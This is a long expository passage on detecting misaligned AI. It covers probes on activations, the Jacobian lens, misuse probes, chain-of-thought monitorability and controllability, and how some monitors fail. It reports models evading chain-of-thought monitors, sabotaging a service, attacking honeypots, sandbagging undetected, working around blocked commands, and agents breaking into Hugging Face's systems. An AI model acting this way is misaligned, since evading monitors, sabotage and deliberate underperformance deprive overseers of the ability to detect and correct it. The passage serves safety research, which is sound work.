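Adding difficult cases to the training data can make the problem worse. If a person is fooled by the photograph and labels the diamond safe, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly and rewards the human simulator for repeating the person's mistake.

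*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the predictor and the person as each having a network of causes and effects. Direct translation would map one network onto the other, but the predictor's network may contain concepts that people don't have, and nobody knows how to specify the right map. A search for any map that fits the training answers might find the human simulator instead.

One strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, while the direct translator can answer differently. Developers could therefore reward a reporter for being sensitive to what is really happening. But a reporter could get this reward without answering correctly, by acting as a human simulator in ordinary cases and changing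 its answer in response to some irrelevant detail in the others.

As with a language model's activations, the developers can record the predictor's entire internal state but have no reliable way to interpret it. They also lack labels for the cases where interpreting it correctly matters most.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Researchers can study a limited version of the problem by building cases in which they know the truth but withhold it from the detector. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets of such cases. *Measurement tampering* means making measurements look good without bringing about the outcome they are meant to indicate. Each example includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred, and a language model has learned to predict them. The detector has to distinguish examples in which all the measurements are positive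 because the outcome occurred from those in which they are all positive because of tampering.

A majority vote can't detect complete tampering, because every measurement agrees. If somebody altered only two sensors out of three, the disagreement reveals the tampering. A detector might learn features from such cases that also appear when the tampering is complete, but only if partial and complete tampering look alike inside the model.

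Some of the techniques tested beat simple baselines on most of the four sets, but none reached the best possible performance. Even perfect detection on these sets would leave some doubt, because the experimenters built the tampering into the examples. A model that learned to tamper during training might do so in ways the examples don't include, particularly if the developers also trained it against the detector. The benchmark's list of future work includes training a policy and measuring more directly whether detection succeeds.

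## Inferring a model's internal state from its activations

If a model could have altered everything else people see, a detector has to work from the model's activations. A developer who runs the model can record these numbers and still not know whether it is deceiving anyone.

Kalman's rank test shows whether an observer can recover the state from limited outputs, so it doesn't help a developer who can read all the model's activations and therefore already has the state. Let x stand for the activations and z for a property of interest, such as whether the model represents its own answer as false. The developer knows x and wants z = φ(x), but doesn't know φ. More precise measurements of x wouldn't solve this, just as a clearer recording wouldn't help someone understand a conversation in a language they don't speak.

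Some properties of a model may be impossible to infer from its current activations, even with the right function. Suppose a model answers honestly unless a question mentions a particular company. While it answers a question about cooking, its activations may contain no trace of this exception, which exists only in the weights.

### Linear probes

The simplest approximation to φ is a linear probe. A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. The probe turns that list into a probability that the property is present:

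p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A real x has thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w · x + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

To train a probe, researchers collect texts that people have labelled as having or lacking the property, run them through the model and save the activations from one layer. An algorithm then adjusts w and b, but not the model, to reduce the average penalty across the texts. The penalty is −ln p for a text with the property and −ln(1 − p) for one without it, so in the example it would be 0.20 if the text had the property and 1.70 if it didn't. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, train linear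 probes this way, averaging w · x over all the tokens in a text. They then use separate texts to choose the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

A linear probe's weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. The probe gives the same score to any two internal states that differ only at right angles to that direction, so each probe has a large unobservable subspace.

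Labeling the data is the hardest part of training a probe to detect deception. Researchers need examples known to be deceptive, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie. A probe trained on these examples might detect the instruction to lie, which would be absent if a model deceived somebody unprompted. The reporter in the diamond thought experiment posed the same difficulty.

### Readable properties that a model may not use

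A probe can also accurately read a representation that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose a model stores an estimate of the user's age in two places, and its later layers use only the second. A probe trained on the first predicts the estimate perfectly, but erasing that copy changes none of the model's answers.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction in its activations by changing the activations and observing the output. If removing the direction changes the answer, the model's computation depends on it in some way, but this doesn't prove that the direction means what its label suggests. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) cites a direction that steered a model's output effectively but may not have represented the model's belief.

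### Feature dictionaries and the Jacobian lens

A probe finds only the property that its designer thought to label. *Feature dictionaries* start without labels. An algorithm looks for a large set of directions d₁, d₂, … such that a few of them, added together, approximate any given list of activations:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Most of the coefficients a are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what each direction, or *feature*, stands for, often by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They might label a feature "deception" because it responds to lies in novels, even though it doesn't respond to a false report about a failed test. The sum is also approximate, so the dictionary can leave out something important.

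Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use words the model could say as their dictionary. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If h is the list of activations at some layer and h_final the list at the last layer, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over many positions in 1,000 texts. J describes how a small change in h typically affects the last layer. Applying J to h, followed by the model's usual final step for scoring words, gives a ranked list of words. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, the list included "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. Neither number appeared in the copied sentence.

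The researchers also tested whether the model used the concepts that the lens detected. They asked it to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

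The lens can help find thoughts that a model doesn't write down. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out bad behaviour that had not appeared before. The lens can therefore provide evidence that a model is aware of being tested, even when it doesn't say so.

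A model can use a property that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. The model continued it correctly, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared when they asked directly about when the events took place. The lens also works poorly for concepts that need more than one token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

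### Observability in robots and state-space models

Some researchers have applied control theory directly to neural networks. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, including attempts to treat a language model as a dynamical system with a state and outputs.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as observable at a layer if a single function, from a class chosen in advance, gives the feature's correct value from the layer's activations for every input. Unlike Kalman's definition, this one depends on which functions the observer may use, so a feature might be observable with a complicated function but not with a linear one.

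No probe met the definition exactly, so the researchers measured how close linear probes came in four models. For the position of the robot's hand, the probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They were less accurate for the robot's next movement, and that accuracy was roughly a third lower on one set of real-world data than on simulated data. Accuracy for the robot's current state was nearly the same on both.

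Buurmeijer and colleagues then used the probes to steer. When a probe's prediction falls outside an allowed range, their controller adds the smallest change to the activations that brings it back to the nearest limit:

u = (limit − prediction) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This guarantees that the prediction is within the range, but not that the robot's behaviour is. With a mug full of coffee, the robot took the handle instead of the rim in 14 percent of 50 attempts without steering and 74 percent with it. In two other tasks it chose the safe object in all 50 attempts. Even 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and Buurmeijer and colleagues claim no safety guarantee.

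State-space language models, such as Mamba, look more like the systems Kalman studied. Each layer carries a hidden state h from one token to the next, using matrices that play the same roles as Kalman's A, B and C. But Mamba recalculates these matrices for every token, and a full model stacks many such layers with nonlinear steps between them. A rank test on one fixed set of matrices therefore can't show whether the whole model is observable.

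*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) explains the observability matrix and Gramian but calculates an *Influence Score* instead, which adds up how strongly a token affects the output at its own position and every later one. In three Mamba models, the average score was about 6 to 11 times as high in the late layers as in the early ones. The score helps show which tokens matter to the computation, but not whether an outsider could recover the hidden state h from the output. A developer can read h directly.

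### A model whose correct internal state is known

In a large language model, nobody knows the correct value of the internal state, so estimates can't be checked against it. Erramilli avoids this problem by training a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on text generated by two independent random processes. Each process has a hidden state that changes over time and affects which symbols appear. Given the symbols so far, Bayes' rule gives the exact belief state for each process, as it did for the robot in the row of squares. The trained model predicted the next symbol about as well as possible, and a linear probe recovered the belief state for the first process almost perfectly.

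Erramilli then tried to steer the first belief to a target value by editing the activations. Erramilli kept the controller and editing method the same but estimated the belief's current value with ten estimators of differing quality, one at a time. Control error rose with estimation error (rank correlation 0.95).

Another test used a deliberately contaminated estimate, made of the first belief plus half of the second. The edits also followed a mixed direction. The average squared distance from the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, compared with 3.56 for an *oracle* that used the exact first belief. The contaminated controller thus achieved about 94 percent of the oracle's improvement. But movement of the second belief, which the edits should have left alone, rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Somebody who checked only the target would have missed this side effect. (Because the estimate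 and the edits were both mixed, the test can't show how much of the effect came from the estimate.)

A better estimate of the process that generated the text doesn't always give better control. The linear probe sometimes produced slightly lower control error than the exact belief about that process did. The controller edits the model's own representation of the process, which the probe may match more closely than the exact belief does. An evaluator therefore can't infer from successful steering that a probe is accurate about the world.

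### Probes for deception and misuse

Probes have detected some kinds of deception very well. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. A probe set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. Wen and colleagues' probe did no better than chance on models trained for human approval, so a probe that detects one kind of deception may not detect another.

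Detecting a harmful request is easier in one respect, because experts can label the request without knowing what the model intends. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed misuse probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. The table compares a linear probe, the probe the researchers selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same texts.

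| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless short security requests | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on ordinary long texts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long texts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
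| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long text because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score −1. In a text of 200 tokens the average is 4.5, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. This can cause false alarms, since a longer text has more harmless passages that might score highly by accident. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the attacks in long texts but flagged 82 percent of the ordinary long texts.

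The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the other 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower measured error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. It remained vulnerable to attackers who adapt their wording to evade it.

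### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with low error rates will produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful sessions and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

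The same monitor would look excellent on a test set in which half the sessions were harmful, because 99 percent of its flags would be correct. When harmful sessions are rare, its error rates are the same, but it has far more harmless sessions to flag by mistake.

At five minutes per flag, reviewing the 1,000 flags would take about 83 hours. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, and a threshold strict enough for that might miss most harmful sessions. A second monitor that examines only the flagged sessions can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about one in 12 of the remaining flags would be real, and the two together would catch about 90 percent of harmful sessions instead of 95. Two probes that read the same layer and were trained on the same examples would probably share many mistakes,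 so the gain would be smaller.

### The cost of recording activations

A probe can run on the same chip as the model and pass on a single score, so it adds little overhead. Saving the activations for later study requires much more storage. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, one set of activations per layer takes up about 200 megabytes for a conversation of 760 tokens, whose text fits in a few kilobytes.

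*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that copies activations into a separate buffer on the chip and exports them in the background. The system slowed large-batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 percent and a live service under moderate load by about 6 percent. The standard method in the programming library PyTorch slowed batch processing by 34 to 60 percent with the more detailed set of recording points.

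The overhead is this low only when the operator records a selection of the activations. Yu and colleagues also turned on all 325 recording points while the model was processing prompts, which is when it produces activations fastest. The connection between the chip and main memory couldn't keep up, and the work took roughly seven to eight times as long. An operator then has to slow the service down or discard some of the records.

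In practice, recording "every activation" is also an idealisation. Many systems save time by calculating attention scores, which govern how much each token draws on the others, without storing the full set in memory. Recording can slightly change the model's calculations too, because it may prevent the software from combining two steps, which alters the rounding. But the output stayed exactly the same at most of the recording points that Yu and colleagues checked.

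### Whether interpretability can certify absence

Researchers disagree about whether *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, could ever be used to certify that a model lacks a property such as deceptiveness. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, one of Kramár's co-authors, argued the same year that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though it could be one useful defence among several.

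The best argument for certifying a model from its mechanism is that a proof can cover inputs nobody has tested. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so testers can try almost none of them. If researchers could prove that every harmful action must pass through one part of the network, and that a safeguard always blocks that part, the result would hold for every prompt. Researchers can already build small transformers from programs they have written, so they know what each component does, but they have no comparable account of a large language model.

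Without such an account, a search can miss a mechanism even if it examines every component. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a harmful answer. Removing one changes nothing because the other takes over, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Erramilli proves a similar result for effects that appear only when two components change together. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to check and about 166 million groups of three. These joint effects aren't always important. In Erramilli's tests of refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, adding up the separate effects explained 98 percent of the variation in new trials, and including pairs brought no detectable improvement.

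A lack of alarms is statistical evidence that a behaviour is absent, but only if the detector can recognise that kind of behaviour. If a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive sessions and raises no alarm in 10,000 representative sessions, the true rate of deception is probably below about 1 in 3,000. But if the model can deceive people in a way that the probe never detects, those sessions provide no evidence about how often it does so. To rule out such deception, researchers would need to know how well the probe detects kinds of deception they have never seen.

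## Inferring what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions

A chain of thought is in ordinary language, so a monitor can read it without interpreting activations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called this an opportunity for AI safety but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect monitorability. Developers now rely on such monitoring, but in the year after the paper appeared, OpenAI's own tests showed the reasoning of its newest models becoming less informative.

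### Faithfulness, monitorability and controllability

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice chemistry question mentions that a professor favours option D. If a model picks D because of that remark but its reasoning mentions only chemistry, the reasoning is unfaithful, even if the chemistry is correct.

*Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the signals it receives. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that it can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor cannot understand it. Monitorability doesn't require completely faithful reasoning. A model doing long multiplication may omit the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work.

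*Controllability* is the model's ability to shape its chain of thought deliberately, for example by avoiding a certain word when told to.

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test so that its code appears to pass. If it writes "I'll delete the test" but leaves out how it found the file, its reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor can easily detect the cheating. If it records every step in a shorthand that nobody else understands, its reasoning is faithful, but the monitor can't read it. A highly controllable model, meaning one that is able to change how it writes its reasoning, might be able to write in either style. Such a model may still be easy to monitor as long as nothing leads it to use that ability.

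### Measuring monitorability

To score a monitor, an evaluator needs to know the right answer, such as whether the professor's remark really influenced the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, used three types of test to establish it:

- *Intervention* tests change one part of the input. For example, the evaluator adds a patient's own diagnosis to a description of symptoms. If the model then gives that diagnosis more often, the addition caused the increase, and the monitor should find evidence of its influence.
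- *Process* tests use problems with few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels before it decays. Every solution the experts listed uses a result from relativity, so the monitor should find one of those results in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
- *Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that the evaluator can verify from the result. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

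OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The monitor was a language model that received only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

The combined score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating and clears 80 percent of honest runs scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

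This score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it allows a fair comparison between a model that often cheats and one that rarely does. For the same reason, a high score doesn't guarantee that most alarms will be correct in real use, where misbehaviour is rare.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because the evaluator can't tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25 percent of the time without a hint and 85 percent with one. The hint must then account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71 percent of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor the full sensitivity score if it flags at least that share. But the true share may be higher. If the model follows the hint in 80 percent of runs and guesses in the rest, the hint causes 94 percent of the hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter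 of the answers the hint caused and still get the full score.

Small effects can also make monitorability scores misleading. During one training run, a model mostly stopped underperforming on a test of deliberate underperformance, which left little for a monitor to detect. The remaining "effects" were largely chance differences between samples, so monitorability seemed to fall. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60 percent of the samples to select questions with a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. The later stages of the run then had too few valid questions to report a score.

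In almost every setting of the December study, monitors that received only the chain of thought did substantially better than those that received only actions and outputs. Monitors that received everything generally did best, and scores tended to rise with longer reasoning. However, OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a task that tested whether a model judging a personal dispute would side with the user, so a good average can hide a kind of behaviour that the monitor rarely detects.

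### Why necessary reasoning reveals more

A language model ordinarily passes its activations through a fixed series of layers once for each token. If a calculation has more dependent steps than one pass can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result. The later steps then depend on text that a monitor can also read.

Suppose an agent needs to compare ten files, find a password and work out which server accepts it. If it can't do all this in one pass, some of the plan will probably appear in its reasoning. Telling a user that a failed task succeeded takes no such planning. This fits a result from Guan and colleagues, who gave models tasks with broken tools or missing information. Some models falsely claimed success, and their reasoning contained no evidence of the lie. By contrast, nearly all the misses they examined in the other outcome-property tests seemed to come from wrong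 labels.

Even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, the reasoning reveals only what the model needs to write. For example, an agent may need to write down a server's address but not its reason for seeking access.

Training also affects what a model writes in its reasoning. If developers reward only the final result, the model has an incentive to write whatever helps it reach that result. If they also punish suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious parts and behave as before. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought.

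A developer can get more reasoning by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. In OpenAI's experiments, this could nearly match a larger model's performance while making the reasoning easier to monitor. The extra computation and slight loss of capability are a *monitorability tax*. Asking the model afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped monitoring, mainly because the question prompted new reasoning; the model's answers alone helped less.

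### Reasoning without text

The argument from necessity weakens when a model can perform more steps of computation before it writes anything. A design called *recurrent depth* would allow this by passing the model's activations through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. If a group of 50 layers can perform 50 dependent steps, ten passes allow up to 500, with no text between them. A developer could try to read the intermediate results from the activations with probes, but they would not appear in the text that a monitor reads.

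Models can also get better at reasoning without writing it down, with no change in architecture, by learning to do more in a single pass. The UK AI Security Institute measured this improvement on competition mathematics problems, allowing no written reasoning. It calculated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model solves half the time. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, the horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The Institute cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Competition mathematics is also very different from planning sabotage on an unfamiliar network, so the figures don't show how long a harmful plan could be before the model had to write it out.

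### The rise in controllability

In March 2026, models' poor control over their written reasoning looked like a good reason to trust it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often noted that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that somebody was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3 percent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

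The test uses harmless instructions to gauge indirectly whether a model with a harmful aim could keep that aim out of its reasoning. A model might be unable to write in lowercase but able to avoid an incriminating sentence, or the reverse. OpenAI therefore treated controllability as an early warning and began to report it for new models.

Two generations later it had risen sharply. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so a fair comparison needs chains of thought of similar length, as in the first row:

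| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed, separate test (UK Institute) | not reported | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (UK Institute) | not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Both tests of controllability show a rise, though they give different levels. The rise also appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI examined. When instructed to, Astra could fill its reasoning with an unrelated scene and still answer a factual question correctly, which suggests it didn't need the written reasoning for that question.

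The cause is uncertain. In the March study, one small open-weight model's controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, whereas Astra's rose. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the difference in controllability. It found that Astra's controllability rose along with its ability to do tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only controllability, which leaves open whether architectural changes contributed to the improvement in that ability.

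### Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI first tested Astra without giving it any reason to avoid detection. Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower for Astra than for Sol across most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

The length of the reasoning didn't explain everything. In the medical test, adding the patient's own diagnosis changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. This reasoning was unfaithful, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help a monitor. In a test involving destructive actions, a gap also remained when the reasoning was longer. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around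 the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or the patient's opinion. In another test, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding what it had done. Monitors that saw everything, including the reasoning, still generally scored lower for Astra than for Sol, so its clearer actions did not make up for its less informative reasoning.

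Reasoning can also lead a monitor to flag an honest run. On the impossible programming tasks, Sol sometimes tried a trick and then reversed it. The monitor flagged some of these runs because of the abandoned trick, even though the final code contained no cheat.

The Institute found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and with more unclear phrases. It expected that a reader with the right context could understand some but not all of these phrases.

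### Astra under adversarial conditions

In its adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed the models to misbehave and, in most cases, to avoid detection. The results therefore show what Astra can do when instructed, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

In one test, models had to complete a real programming task while also sabotaging a copy of an OpenAI service, for example by disabling its monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. A monitor designed for the test that also read the actions almost always caught Astra. That monitor was tuned to miss as little as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so it might be impractical in everyday use. OpenAI's own monitoring system sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the highest priority, which alerts the security team at once.

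In another test, experimenters asked Astra to attack a *honeypot*, a vulnerable target they had planted. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when they said that such a monitor existed. A monitor that also read Astra's actions caught them all. The drop in detection is worrying because nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. However, the experimenters had told Astra exactly what the monitor could and couldn't read, which a model in ordinary use might not know.

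OpenAI also looked for *steganography*, meaning useful reasoning concealed in text that appears to be about something else. It asked the models to do programming work while secretly solving hard mathematics problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with full access always detected this. OpenAI concludes that the danger may largely be limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning. But the monitor had an advantage because its instructions were to look for irrelevant mathematics. And if the Institute's time horizon is even roughly right, the range of tasks that require no written reasoning has grown considerably.

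### Deliberate underperformance

Actions reveal much less when a model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability, for instance to make a dangerous skill look weaker than it is. A deliberate wrong answer can be identical to an honest mistake, so the two are indistinguishable states to a monitor that receives only the answer. The monitor needs another signal, and the chain of thought has been the most useful one.

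OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading a model's reasoning. Astra and Sol were told to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both did, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. The researchers then examined the questions that a model had answered correctly before the instruction and wrongly after it. When the models were also told to avoid detection, a monitor looking specifically for sandbagging still caught Sol in nearly every case, but it caught Astra less than 11 percent of the time. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it never caught Astra.

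Some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes, which no monitor should flag. But such mistakes would affect Sol's result too, and the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's wrong answers, so ordinary mistakes can't explain most of the difference.

Reading the full record didn't reliably reveal sandbagging. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system flagged almost none of either model's sandbagging on multiple-choice questions. On the programming tasks, it flagged only 2.1 percent of Astra's sandbagging when Astra was trying to avoid detection, and less than half when Astra wasn't. OpenAI accepts that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

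The same ability could distort tests of monitorability. Astra cheated on impossible programming tasks with fewer signs in its reasoning when told to be less monitorable, but it didn't become more monitorable when told to. Astra therefore didn't show that it could make itself look easier to monitor by being unusually open, though a model that did so in other ways could give a developer a falsely reassuring result.

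### What changes monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined how training and design affect controllability and reasoning without text. Models did more without text if their initial training had left them with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also led models to do more without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

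Developers aim for lower perplexity in initial training, so they can't easily avoid this cause by giving up an optional technique. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. This is less hopeful than the conclusion in December 2025, when two large training runs showed no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning.

Both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors in some of the experiments. A developer therefore can't use a controllability score to calculate how much a monitor will miss.

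The trend continued with the next release, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of evaluation awareness. The commentary adds that monitors that receive both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

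Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output, measured by the mutual information between the two. The method uses no monitor, so the model isn't directly rewarded for satisfying one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

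This is encouraging, but predicting an output is easier than explaining it. Suppose a model deliberately chooses wrong answer B and gives a false argument for B in its reasoning. A reader could predict the output perfectly from that reasoning without learning that the error was deliberate. To show that the method helps with sandbagging, researchers would have to test it on models that can already conceal sandbagging as well as Astra can.

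### Whether Astra is better aligned

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol and harder to monitor. Both claims may be true, but the difficulty of monitoring Astra affects how much evidence there is that it is better aligned.

The commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* argues that evaluations will become more misleading as models advance, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's scores may be a step backwards. It also expects that chain-of-thought monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. A possible example is the replayed coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour there by judging the chain of thought, which is less likely to contain incriminating information in Astra's case. If the monitor was only 47 percent as likely to catch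 a violation by Astra as one by Sol, equal rates of misbehaviour would produce these counts.

There is no direct evidence that the monitor's performance fell that far on these tasks. Other results are based on the models' actions, not their reasoning, and show differences too large to dismiss as a change in writing style. When a second model blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. When Sol met a warning or a denial of access, it looked for another way to finish the task in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. In very hard security exercises with a honeypot nearby, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

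These results still come from tests. To predict behaviour elsewhere, a developer needs some idea of why the model held back, and it may have done so because it suspected a test. Its reasoning used to be the best evidence of why. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for misconduct that looks like honest failure, such as sandbagging, and for predictions about situations unlike the tests. It is weaker for conspicuous acts such as attacking a server, which monitors can detect from the actions alone.

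OpenAI acknowledges that a zero rate of attack on two planted targets doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit. It also says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some threshold, for which it gives no figure, without new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. The alternatives it is investigating include monitoring activations and training models to confess. But a confession is also an output of the model, so a developer would need independent evidence that the model confesses when it has something to hide.

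## Oversight with gaps in coverage, time and access

In OpenAI's honeypot test, a monitor that read both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. Outside a test, such a monitor helps only if it is running when an agent misbehaves and its alarm reaches someone who can stop the agent in time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation on which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running.

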